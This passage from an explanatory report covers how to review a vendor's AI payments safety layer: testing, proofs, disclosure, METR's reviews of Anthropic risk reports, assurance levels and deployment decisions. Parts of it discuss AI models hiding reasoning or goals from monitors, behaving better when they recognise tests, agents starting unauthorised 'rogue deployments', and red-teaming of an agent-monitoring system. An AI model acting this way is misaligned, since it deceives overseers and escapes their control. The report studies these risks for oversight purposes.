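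Cortes and Lawrence calculate that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. Scores correlated significantly with later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence rather than correctness, but this indirect evidence still suggests that a vendor's rejected paper should worry a buyer more than an accepted one should reassure them.

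A vendor whose paper is rejected can submit it elsewhere. If every rejected paper had a 15% chance of acceptance at each new venue, nearly half would be accepted within four more attempts, though the weakest papers probably have a lower chance. A buyer therefore learns more from the reviewers' comments than from the verdict, and can ask the vendor for all of them, including those from venues that rejected the paper.

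### Whether an AI reviewer can stand in

A language model can review a paper in minutes. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models' judgements of AI safety research match those of experts. A model wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. For each pair, the model being tested has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

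The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77%. They got that figure by drawing each proposal's score at random from researchers in a different discussion pair. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Baig and colleagues report that leading models scored from about 41% to 60% on 92 pairs of proposals. Sixty per cent is about 55 pairs, and someone flipping a coin would usually get between 37 and 55 right, so the whole range is hard to tell from guessing. Claude Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which luck would rarely produce. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on the 92 pairs, although both were among the leading models on general tests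 of AI agents.

The human judgments used for comparison are also unreliable. Before the discussions and the filtering for confidence, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Other tests have a similar problem. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge the soundness of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, using conference reviewers' scores as labels. When a model disagrees with a label, either the model or the reviewer may be wrong.

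Models do better on narrower tasks. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat the expert baseline at designing experiments for a fixed problem. Models can also find faults. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which AI agents spent up to six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors rejected both of the papers the agents wrote, but AI reviews requested by the agents had already raised many of the same problems. The agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

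A reviewer could ask several AI models to list everything that might be wrong with the report, then have a person decide which items matter. An AI verdict that the vendor's framework is "sound" should carry almost no weight.

### Running the tests again

Replication means repeating someone else's test to see whether the result recurs. If another team reruns the vendor's own 2,000 cases on the same version of the layer and again finds no misses, it has ruled out little more than a counting mistake. It learns more by testing the layer on 2,000 new cases written using the same method, because the original result might have depended on the vendor's choice of cases.

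Suppose the new cases produce three misses, where the vendor's produced none. If both sets were equally hard, all three misses would fall in the new set by chance one time in eight, so the two results don't conflict. Six misses would all fall in the new set only one time in 64, and the team should look for a difference between the sets. If the sets are comparable and the vendor reported every run, the team can pool the results. Three misses in 4,000 cases give an upper bound of about 0.19% on the miss rate, still nearly twice what the vendor claims.

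A replication can also fail because the second team set the system up differently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model on the same puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9%, at lower cost, with software that also preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. OpenAI promoted the higher figure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Both scores are correct, and readers can tell why they differ because ARC Prize published both set-ups.

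The vendor's layer might do well when it reads an invoice along with the emails around it, and badly when it reads the invoice alone. A team that can't reproduce the vendor's result should therefore try the vendor's set-up before reporting a failure. But the buyer needs the result from the set-up its own agents will use.

### What a proof covers

A proof assistant, such as the program Lean, accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from stated assumptions by fixed rules. A machine-checked proof covers every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. The vendor could use one to prove this statement:

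for every action *a*, if score(*a*) < threshold, the layer does not forward *a* to the bank

No number of test cases could establish this as firmly. But the theorem applies to a mathematical description of the layer, so somebody still has to check that the running software matches it. The theorem also doesn't cover payments that never reach the layer, such as those from an old month-end program.

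Most importantly, the theorem doesn't link low scores to harm. A layer that gave every action the top score would satisfy the theorem, because no action would fall below the threshold, but it would let every fraud through. The vendor could also claim to prove that its layer stops all harmful actions by defining a harmful action as one with a low score. Whether a payment is really harmful depends on who owns the bank account and what the supplier was owed, and a proof can only assume such facts.

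In 2017 the security researchers Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2, then the standard protection for Wi-Fi networks, by tricking devices into reinstalling an encryption key they had already used. The attack targeted an exchange of messages that other researchers had formally proved secure. Their proof was correct, but its model did not include the step where a device installs the key.

Buyers will probably see more proofs in sales material, because AI has made them much easier to produce. Claude Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, or write it in a form that a program can check, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*. The reviewer can leave the steps to the proof assistant and concentrate on the theorem's statement and assumptions. It helps to have someone who hasn't read the vendor's brochure translate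 the formal statement into plain English. The reviewer can also replace the vendor's layer with a useless one, such as one that gives every action the top score, and check whether the theorem still holds.

### What the vendor has to publish

Nobody outside can review or replicate the vendor's test without a proper description of it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They developed it in consultation with 23 experts and say it would be fairly easy to extend to other fields. Its checklist has six parts, which adapt to the payments layer like this:

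| Part of STREAM | What the vendor would publish | What it could keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The harms covered, the result that would refute the claim, and one sample invoice with the layer's decision | The remaining cases |
| Test construction and grading | The number of cases and templates, who labelled them, and how often the labellers agreed | The templates |
| Elicitation | The exact version, which other safeguards were on, and which model wrote the fake invoices | The blocking threshold |
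| Performance | Misses and false blocks with margins of error, the number of runs, and results with parts of the layer switched off | The attacks that worked |
| Baseline | Results with payment caps and the supplier list alone | The buyer's actual caps |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, whether the vendor fixed the failure conditions in advance, and any notable disagreement about the results | Details of a weakness it hasn't yet fixed |

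STREAM grades how a test is reported, not the quality of the test, so a vendor could get full marks for honestly describing a poor test, though readers could at least see that it was poor.

*What information should AI evaluators share?* covers much of the same ground as STREAM. The Canadian AI Safety Institute contributed it to a series by the AAIMES Network, an international network of government institutes. It also recommends that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, which STREAM's summary checklist leaves out. An architecture needs a few more items than either document lists, because both mainly address tests of models. The vendor should publish a diagram of the layer's components, a list of the routes by which an action could bypass them, and a dated log of changes.

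The AAIMES Network accepts three main reasons for withholding parts of an evaluation. Some test data is dangerous in itself, publishing successful attacks would give criminals instructions, and published test questions end up in the training data of later models. The last reason may justify withholding most of the test cases, since a developer can generate many imitations of the ones it has seen. The vendor also has commercial reasons to protect its formula, rules and customers' names.

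None of these reasons justifies withholding the number of test runs, the definition of harm, the number of misses, the version tested or who paid for the test. A fraudster gains almost nothing from knowing that the layer missed three of 2,000 cases, and a competitor can't use that figure to copy a product.

For details that have to stay private, the AAIMES Network distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. A working attack on the layer would go to the vendor in full and to a trusted body under suitable controls, and the public would get a general description. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an independent third party see whatever the developer leaves out of the report, and that the report include a statement from that party. In the hypothetical case, the reviewer could confirm in two sentences that the threshold exists, that the vendor set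 it before the test and that it matches the one in use.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that an outside tester can publish a good deal about a proprietary product. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, got access on 26 October and reported early findings four days later. The report names the configurations tested, including one with the system-level filters off and one with no biological safeguards. With only the filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, but an updated variant that OpenAI then supplied refused every request in that test. Readers can tell which safeguard was weak and at what stage, and that the production version, with all its safeguards on, had refused throughout.

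### Publishing the design or publishing the results

Cryptographers publish their designs and keep only the keys secret. They assume an enemy will eventually learn how a system works, so its security has to rest on something easy to replace. The history of SIKE, a method for agreeing on encryption keys that was meant to withstand quantum computers, shows how much open study achieves. Its designers published it in full, and specialists had been studying the underlying idea since 2011. In July 2022 NIST, which was choosing new encryption standards, moved SIKE into a further round of its competition.

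In July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack on SIKE, an encryption method being considered for standardization. The attack recovered a SIKE key in about an hour on a single processor core, using a 1997 theorem that nobody had thought to apply to SIKE. Eleven years of open study had not established that the method was secure. But because the design was public, people outside the project could find the flaw, and it became known before SIKE became a standard. If the design had been secret, a criminal might have been the first outsider to find the flaw.

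If the vendor published how its index works and hid only the threshold, as cryptographers publish their algorithms and hide only the key, a fraudster could find the threshold by sending invoices and watching which ones go through. Fraud detection has no equivalent of a cryptographic key, which is far too long to guess, so the vendor can reasonably keep its rules private to slow attackers down. It then needs other evidence that the layer would survive a leak, such as a failed attack by a team that knew the rules.

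Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, keeps its system proprietary but publishes its safety record. In a 2025 paper in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 85% fewer that caused suspected serious injuries or worse. The researchers work for Waymo, but the company releases crash data that outsiders can analyse and has commissioned outside audits.

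Human drivers in the United States cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would have caused fewer than one over the paper's 56.7 million miles. The paper is therefore good evidence about injuries but very weak evidence about deaths. Waymo also has two advantages that the vendor lacks, because crashes are hard to hide and human drivers provide a ready-made baseline.

The vendor could still publish results in the same way by pooling its customers' records. Ten customers like this buyer would together face 1,000 harmful actions a month, so three months without a miss would support the 99.9% claim. A single buyer would need two and a half years. The customers would have to look for misses, for example by checking every payment they later had to recover, and report them to somebody other than the vendor. Pooled records would mostly show how the layer handles the agents' own mistakes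 and would reveal little about a fraudster who hasn't attacked yet. A better model for that danger is the cryptographers' approach, in which outsiders study the design and try to break it.

### A first check for self-published frameworks

Many frameworks reach buyers without outside scrutiny, as white papers on the developer's website or manuscripts in a public archive that accepts uploads from anyone. The archive gives some manuscripts a reference number, which makes them easy to cite but does not indicate their quality. Too few people are able to do a full review of every such framework, so buyers need a quick way to decide which ones to review in full.

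Good writing used to be a rough sign of effort, but AI has made it nearly useless as one. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI-written research proposals with papers that researchers published in the same fields in 2026. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. An AI-drafted framework may therefore look better than it is.

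That is no reason to throw it out. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design studies better than the published work of a leading political scientist, though they mostly fail to pick better questions. A developer with a good question and an AI assistant could produce something valuable. The first check should look at what the framework contains, whoever or whatever wrote it, and one person can do it in an afternoon:

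1. Look for a claim that a test could refute. It should name a use and give a number or a clear yes-or-no outcome.
2. Have two people apply the definitions separately to the same ten actions. If they disagree on half of them, the framework isn't ready to test.
3. Find out whether anything runs. Without code, a demonstration or an interface, there is only an argument to review.
4. Look up ten of the references at random. If a fifth of them don't exist or don't support the text, ten will reveal at least one of these about 89% of the time.
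5. Look for a comparison with an ordinary safeguard, or at least a reason to expect the new one to do better.
6. Send the developer one specific objection. A changed claim or a new test is a good sign. Another paragraph of caveats is a bad one, as it was with the AI agents whose papers the experts rejected.

Reviewers should return a framework that fails the first or third item to its developer and explain why, since a full review would have nothing to test. Frameworks that are weak on the other items should get lower priority. The developer's job title and university affiliation, or lack of one, shouldn't count for or against the framework.

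The hypothetical vendor would have had a mixed result. Its layer runs and customers can submit actions to it, but its original claim was too vague to test. The vendor resolved this objection by agreeing to the rewritten claim, and that agreement was a good reason to spend thirty business days reviewing the product.

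## Judging the safety argument and writing the opinion

By this stage the reviewer has test counts, the attack team's log and perhaps a proof about part of the layer. The vendor uses this evidence in a safety case to argue that the layer is safe enough for the buyer's million actions a month, and the reviewer has to decide whether the evidence supports that conclusion. The reviewer then writes an opinion for people who will never see the layer's code or the test cases.

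### Reading a safety case claim by claim

For each claim, the reviewer looks for the evidence behind it, works out what finding would defeat it, and notes anything that rests only on the vendor's word. The notes on the payments layer might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it | What rests on the vendor's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment goes through the layer | The bank's records match the layer's log | One payment with no log entry | Nobody can edit the log |
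| Harmful payments rarely get a high score | 2,000 new cases | Six misses, or cases unlike the buyer's invoices | Nobody at the vendor saw the cases beforehand |
| Nothing overrides a block | Access records, and failed attempts to switch the layer off | An account that can release blocked payments | The vendor's support staff have no such account |
| The tested version is the one in use | Matching hashes and 300 replayed actions | Different decisions on replay | The vendor reports every change |

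Notes like these can't reveal what the vendor left out. The reviewer should therefore list every way a bad payment could leave the buyer's account before reading the safety case, then check whether the case covers each one. The list would include the agent emailing a clerk who then pays by hand, a route missing from the vendor's argument. Someone who reads the case first tends to think in its categories and can easily overlook that route.

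METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best published examples of this kind of reading. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. Its general claims were that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It also examined nine routes to sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of later models.

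METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades 16 claims separately. For each claim, METR judged whether the information was adequate and the reasoning sound, and said whether it agreed. It agreed with 14 claims and mostly agreed with the other two. It classed an objection as minor if it was very unlikely to change the main conclusion, significant if it added real doubt about a claim, and critical if it would probably affect the main conclusion. The final review lists nine minor issues, three significant issues and no critical issues. An earlier draft had 17 minor and six significant issues, many of which Anthropic addressed.

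One significant issue was hidden motives. Anthropic argued that a model with bad intentions would have to plan its deception in its written reasoning, where monitors would probably notice it. METR replied that a model may not need to plan to keep quiet about a goal, because training could make it a habit. METR still thought this unlikely to create much risk in a model as limited as Opus 4. It also asked Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, so readers would know what finding would change the conclusion.

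The review also shows how a reviewer can check a developer's claims, and why follow-up questions matter even when the developer is honest. METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that training hadn't pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

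METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers and so couldn't repeat them. It managed only one interview before publication, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. The payments reviewer can easily use the same interview method by talking to the vendor's two engineers separately, before either has read the vendor's written answers.

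### "False" and "not established"

Finding that the evidence for a claim is weak is different from finding that the claim is false. METR separated these findings in its next two reviews.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. The model might have behaved better in Anthropic's alignment tests because it recognised them as tests, and those tests had missed some mild misbehaviour, so there might be more still undetected. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

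Weeks of public use are good evidence against frequent or obvious misbehaviour, but weaker evidence against sabotage that is rare or well hidden. The same applies to the payments layer. In three months of use, about 300 harmful actions would have reached it. If the buyer lost no money in that time, and would have noticed any loss, that supports a miss rate of at most 1%, a limit ten times the vendor's figure.

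By May 2026 METR was more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with this conclusion but judged the evidence for it inadequate, for three main reasons:

- Anthropic relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and its own earlier research had found that people judge such questions poorly.
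- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".
- The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

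A customer who doesn't answer the vendor's question may be the one with a problem. Suppose the vendor asks ten customers whether the layer has ever let a bad payment through. Nine say no, the tenth doesn't reply, and the vendor reports that all ten said no. The statistical difference is small, since ten clean answers are consistent with up to 26% of customers having had a problem, and nine with up to 28%. But the reviewer should call the customer who didn't reply, because that customer might be in a dispute with the vendor over a lost payment.

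Reviewers should also state where the support for a conclusion came from. If it came from outside the developer's argument, reviewers who later rely on the same argument without that outside evidence may reach a false conclusion, and nobody will notice.

### A statement that was nearly true

Six months later, METR returned to the possibility it had accused Anthropic of overlooking. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible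 that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, and it concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

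The public statement may have been accurate, since "not yet by a factor of 2" is compatible with 1.97, but readers couldn't tell how close the estimate was to two or how unsure Anthropic was. A reviewer should treat that omission as a fault even if the statement was true. The vendor could make the same mistake with its limit of 1,000 wrongly blocked actions a month. If the layer would have blocked 985 harmless actions during the month in silent mode, "fewer than 1,000" would be true of that month, but the margin of error is about 60 either way. The vendor should report both the 985 and the margin.

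METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to check and might overstate the improvement.

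Outsiders can't examine most of the reasoning behind this estimate. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, based on internal benchmark scores, training data and about 15 interviews. Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster.

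That is a serious reason, since METR's concern was the speed of progress. But it leaves the public to rely on METR's reputation because they can't see the argument for its conclusion. One remedy is to show the full report to someone else with the authority to judge it. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena it. For the payments layer, the second team that rechecks the reviewer's cases could read the unredacted report and check whether the redacted passages support the conclusion.

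### Who controls the text

METR's agreements with developers have varied a good deal:

| Review | What METR received | Who controlled the published text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | The unredacted report, internal documents, written answers and staff calls | Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement, and changed nothing |
| Four-company report, early 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, their raw reasoning and other non-public information | Companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, but had no right to approve the report |
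| Acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal scores, computing and training data, surveys and interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether findings depended on it |

In October 2025, Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in Anthropic's own report. METR considered what kind of material was missing, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions were fairly balanced against the public's interest in transparency, and whether any of them affected its disagreements with the report. It found the redactions reasonable. Anthropic had marked each one in place, so readers knew the rest of the text was intact.

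METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It did not seek their approval, but it made minor edits in response to their comments.

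METR discloses several limits of the exercise. Any company could have left without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers wouldn't know if a fifth company had joined and withdrawn. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. To protect its working relationships, it also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and this disclosure makes them more credible. But the report can't show how a company that expected a bad result would have behaved.

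One sentence in the payments contract can keep the vendor from withdrawing unnoticed, by requiring the reviewer to publish a notice if the vendor withdraws. The contract should also require the reviewer to mark each redaction where it occurs, give the reason for it, and state whether the conclusion depends on the redacted material.

### From risk reports to a safety layer

None of these METR reviews assessed a commercial safety layer. Anthropic's risk reports concern catastrophes that haven't happened, so METR had to judge arguments rather than count incidents. The payments reviewer can count bad payments, and should trust that count over any argument about why the layer should work. METR also had outside evidence because many people use Claude, whereas few have used the vendor's layer and their experience is mostly private.

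METR's methods are well suited to reviewing a safety layer. A reviewer can grade each claim separately, question staff who haven't seen the official answers, and review the safety case as first received. METR published two reviews in March, one of the original report and one of a revised version, and recommended the first. If a reviewer publishes only a verdict on the corrected version, readers can't tell how good the vendor's unaided reasoning was.

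Reading the safety argument also doesn't replace attacking the product. METR has done both for AI companies, as separate projects. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

### An adviser who signed without reading

A Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the Nimrod for the Ministry of Defence the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer appointed by the British government to investigate, published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

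Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". Among them was the danger of fire around a hot-air duct close to the fuel system, the probable site of the fire. BAE Systems had given the ministry the impression that the work was complete. The independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, sent a poorly briefed representative to the key handover meeting and later signed off the work without having read BAE Systems' reports.

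Haddon-Cave blamed all three organisations and traced much of the failure to a shared belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. That belief took the place of the analysis. METR's reliance on weeks without incidents was a milder form of the same reasoning, but METR stated it openly, so readers could discount it. In the Nimrod case, QinetiQ's signature may even have done harm, since people who might have read the reports themselves could assume an independent expert already had.

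As the simplest safeguard, the opinion on the payments layer should list every hazard that is still open and name the documents the reviewer read in full, those the reviewer sampled and those nobody on the team opened. Having to disclose unread documents in a signed opinion would probably lead the reviewer to read the safety case.

### How much assurance the review gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies. The access levels AL1 to AL3 describe what a reviewer may see, whereas an AAL describes how far others can rely on the conclusion:

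| Level | Duration | Typical access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, filters switched on or off, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documents, basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Achievable now |
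| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, safety cases, samples of logs, incident records, interviews across the company | Negligence, gaps between policy and practice, cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas nobody sampled, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs, changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, collusion, tampered hardware supplies | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
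| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion methods, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on significant investment beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

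An assurance level measures confidence in the audit's conclusions, not the quality of the company's safeguards, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that the safeguards are very poor. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic came close to AAL-2 in length and access, but covered one question rather than the company's safety practices as a whole.

The payments review doesn't fit neatly into one level either. The reviewer could use the scores, the records of earlier test runs and staff interviews to catch cherry-picked results, as at AAL-2. But the review lasts 30 business days and relies on the vendor's word for several important points, so AAL-1 is the safer label. Brundage and colleagues note that, by some standards in other fields, work at this level isn't thorough enough to count as an audit.

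The wording of the opinion should reflect the level of assurance. The reviewer can directly state what the team counted, such as the number of misses in a test. For other points, such as whether the system has a secret override, the reviewer can write only that the team found no sign of one.

### Four forms of opinion

Financial auditors have long had standard forms for bad news. Under the international standard ISA 705, the form depends on what went wrong and how much of the subject it affects:

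| | The problem affects one part | The problem affects the claim as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence shows that the claim is wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| There is too little evidence to judge | Qualified opinion | No opinion, or "disclaimer" |

If neither problem arises, the opinion is unqualified, which here means "without reservations". The four drafts below imagine different outcomes for the vendor's rewritten claim. An unqualified opinion would need the larger test:

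> The tests support the claim for the tested version and settings, at assurance level AAL-1. The layer missed four of 10,510 new cases in the buyer's usual mix, which supports a miss rate of at most 0.09%. Even if all four were among the 1,051 cases that the buyer's existing controls would let through, the layer would stop at least 99% of those. During its month in silent mode, it would have wrongly blocked 610 actions. In two weeks, a skilled team found no attack that worked twice. We found no payment that bypassed the layer and no way to override a block, but we relied on the vendor's word that its support staff cannot override one.

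A qualified opinion would suit a gap in one part of the evidence:

> The tests support the claim at assurance level AAL-1 for the tested version and settings, except for disclosures of payment records. The test copy had no email connection, so we couldn't test whether the layer stops an agent from sending payment records outside the company. The buyer shouldn't rely on the layer for that purpose until somebody tests it.

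If the layer clearly failed, the opinion would be adverse:

> The claim is false for the tested version and settings. The layer missed 11 of 2,000 new cases, and all parties had agreed beforehand that six would refute the claim. The true miss rate is probably at least 0.3%, three times what the vendor claims. Seven of the 11 misses were second payments of genuine invoices.

The reviewer would give no opinion if the vendor refused access and the test was too small to settle the matter:

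> We express no opinion on the claim. The layer missed three of 2,000 new cases, which neither rules out nor confirms a miss rate of 0.1%. Because the vendor withheld its threshold, rules and earlier test records, we can't tell whether the layer still has the settings we tested. This is not a finding that the layer is unsafe.

A vendor with three misses in 2,000 might prefer to weaken its claim to a miss rate of at most 0.4%, which the result supports. The reviewer can accept that if the opinion mentions the original claim and the reason for the change.

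In May 2026, METR accepted the conclusion but rejected the argument, so its position doesn't fit any one of these forms. A reviewer in that position should give two opinions, one on the deployment claim and one on the safety case. The buyer needs the first to decide about this version, and can use the second to judge how far to trust the vendor's reasoning about the next one.

### What the report contains

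Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to have a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They would publish a summary or redacted version and give the full report to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. For the payments layer, the buyer should also get the full report, under a non-disclosure agreement. It could have these parts:

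1. The opinion, its form and its assurance level, on the first page.
2. The exact claim, with the hashes and settings of the tested version.
3. The reviewers' names, skills and conflicts of interest, and who paid them.
4. What the reviewer requested, received and didn't receive, and which documents the team read.
5. The methods and results, with margins of error and a grade for each claim.
6. Every point that rests on the vendor's word, and every hazard still open.
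7. Disagreements within the team, and the vendor's reply.
8. The redactions, the reasons for them and their effect on the conclusion.
9. Recommendations.
10. The conditions under which each finding expires.

The expiry conditions matter because AI products change faster than most things auditors examine. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* in the February risk report explicitly covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover.

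Brundage and colleagues recommend matching each check to how quickly its subject changes, so the findings on the payments layer should expire at different times. The miss rate would lapse when the vendor retrains the model or changes the threshold, or when the buyer's agents start doing something other than paying invoices. The finding that no payment bypasses the layer would lapse when the buyer changes its payment software, even if the vendor has changed nothing. The attack team's result would lapse after a year, or sooner if anyone got the same fraudulent payment through twice.

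## Deciding on deployment when the evidence is incomplete

Suppose the larger test of the payments layer, with 10,510 cases, would take another three months, but the buyer's board has to decide now what the agents may do. The board has the vendor's 2,000 clean cases and a reviewer's opinion that neither supports nor rejects the claim.

Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, argues that a deployment decision should cover a use of AI at a stated scope, including what the system may do by itself, who checks it, how much work it handles and the maximum amount involved. An agent that recommends payments, one that pays after a clerk approves and one that pays alone up to a limit need three separate decisions. Evidence from a closely supervised agent doesn't carry over to a less supervised one.

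### Five options

| Option | When it fits | What the board needs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The claim failed, or one miss would do damage the buyer can't survive or undo | An adverse opinion, or proof that nothing else limits the loss |
| Wait | An affordable test could change the decision | A named test, a date and the result that would settle the matter |
| Deploy in a narrow use | The evidence covers part of the work | Test results for that part, with the old method as a fallback |
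| Deploy in stages | The expected loss is acceptable at each stage | A limit on losses, a way to detect misses and a working off switch |
| Deploy fully | Losses are small or recoverable, or the evidence is strong | A miss rate low enough for the full volume, on the version in use |

The board needs more evidence when a miss would do more harm or when the buyer could undo less of it. If the bank can recover 80% of a $20,000 payment to the wrong account, the buyer loses $4,000. But a fraudster may move the money within hours, and nobody can recall leaked payment records. The board could therefore let agents pay long-standing suppliers while a clerk still approves every change of bank details. A regulator also has to consider who bears the loss, since the buyer can accept a risk to its own money but not to its suppliers' data.

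*When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?* (2026), a paper on industrial AI, sets cautious defaults for deployment. Even when the benefit is stable, the next step is only monitored acceptance testing or phased deployment. When the benefit is limited to certain conditions, use is restricted and the old method is kept as a fallback. When the evidence is weak or conflicting, the next step is more testing, a redesign or a delay.

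### What a missed action costs

The board can estimate its losses with one multiplication:

expected monthly loss = harmful attempts × miss rate × cost per missed action

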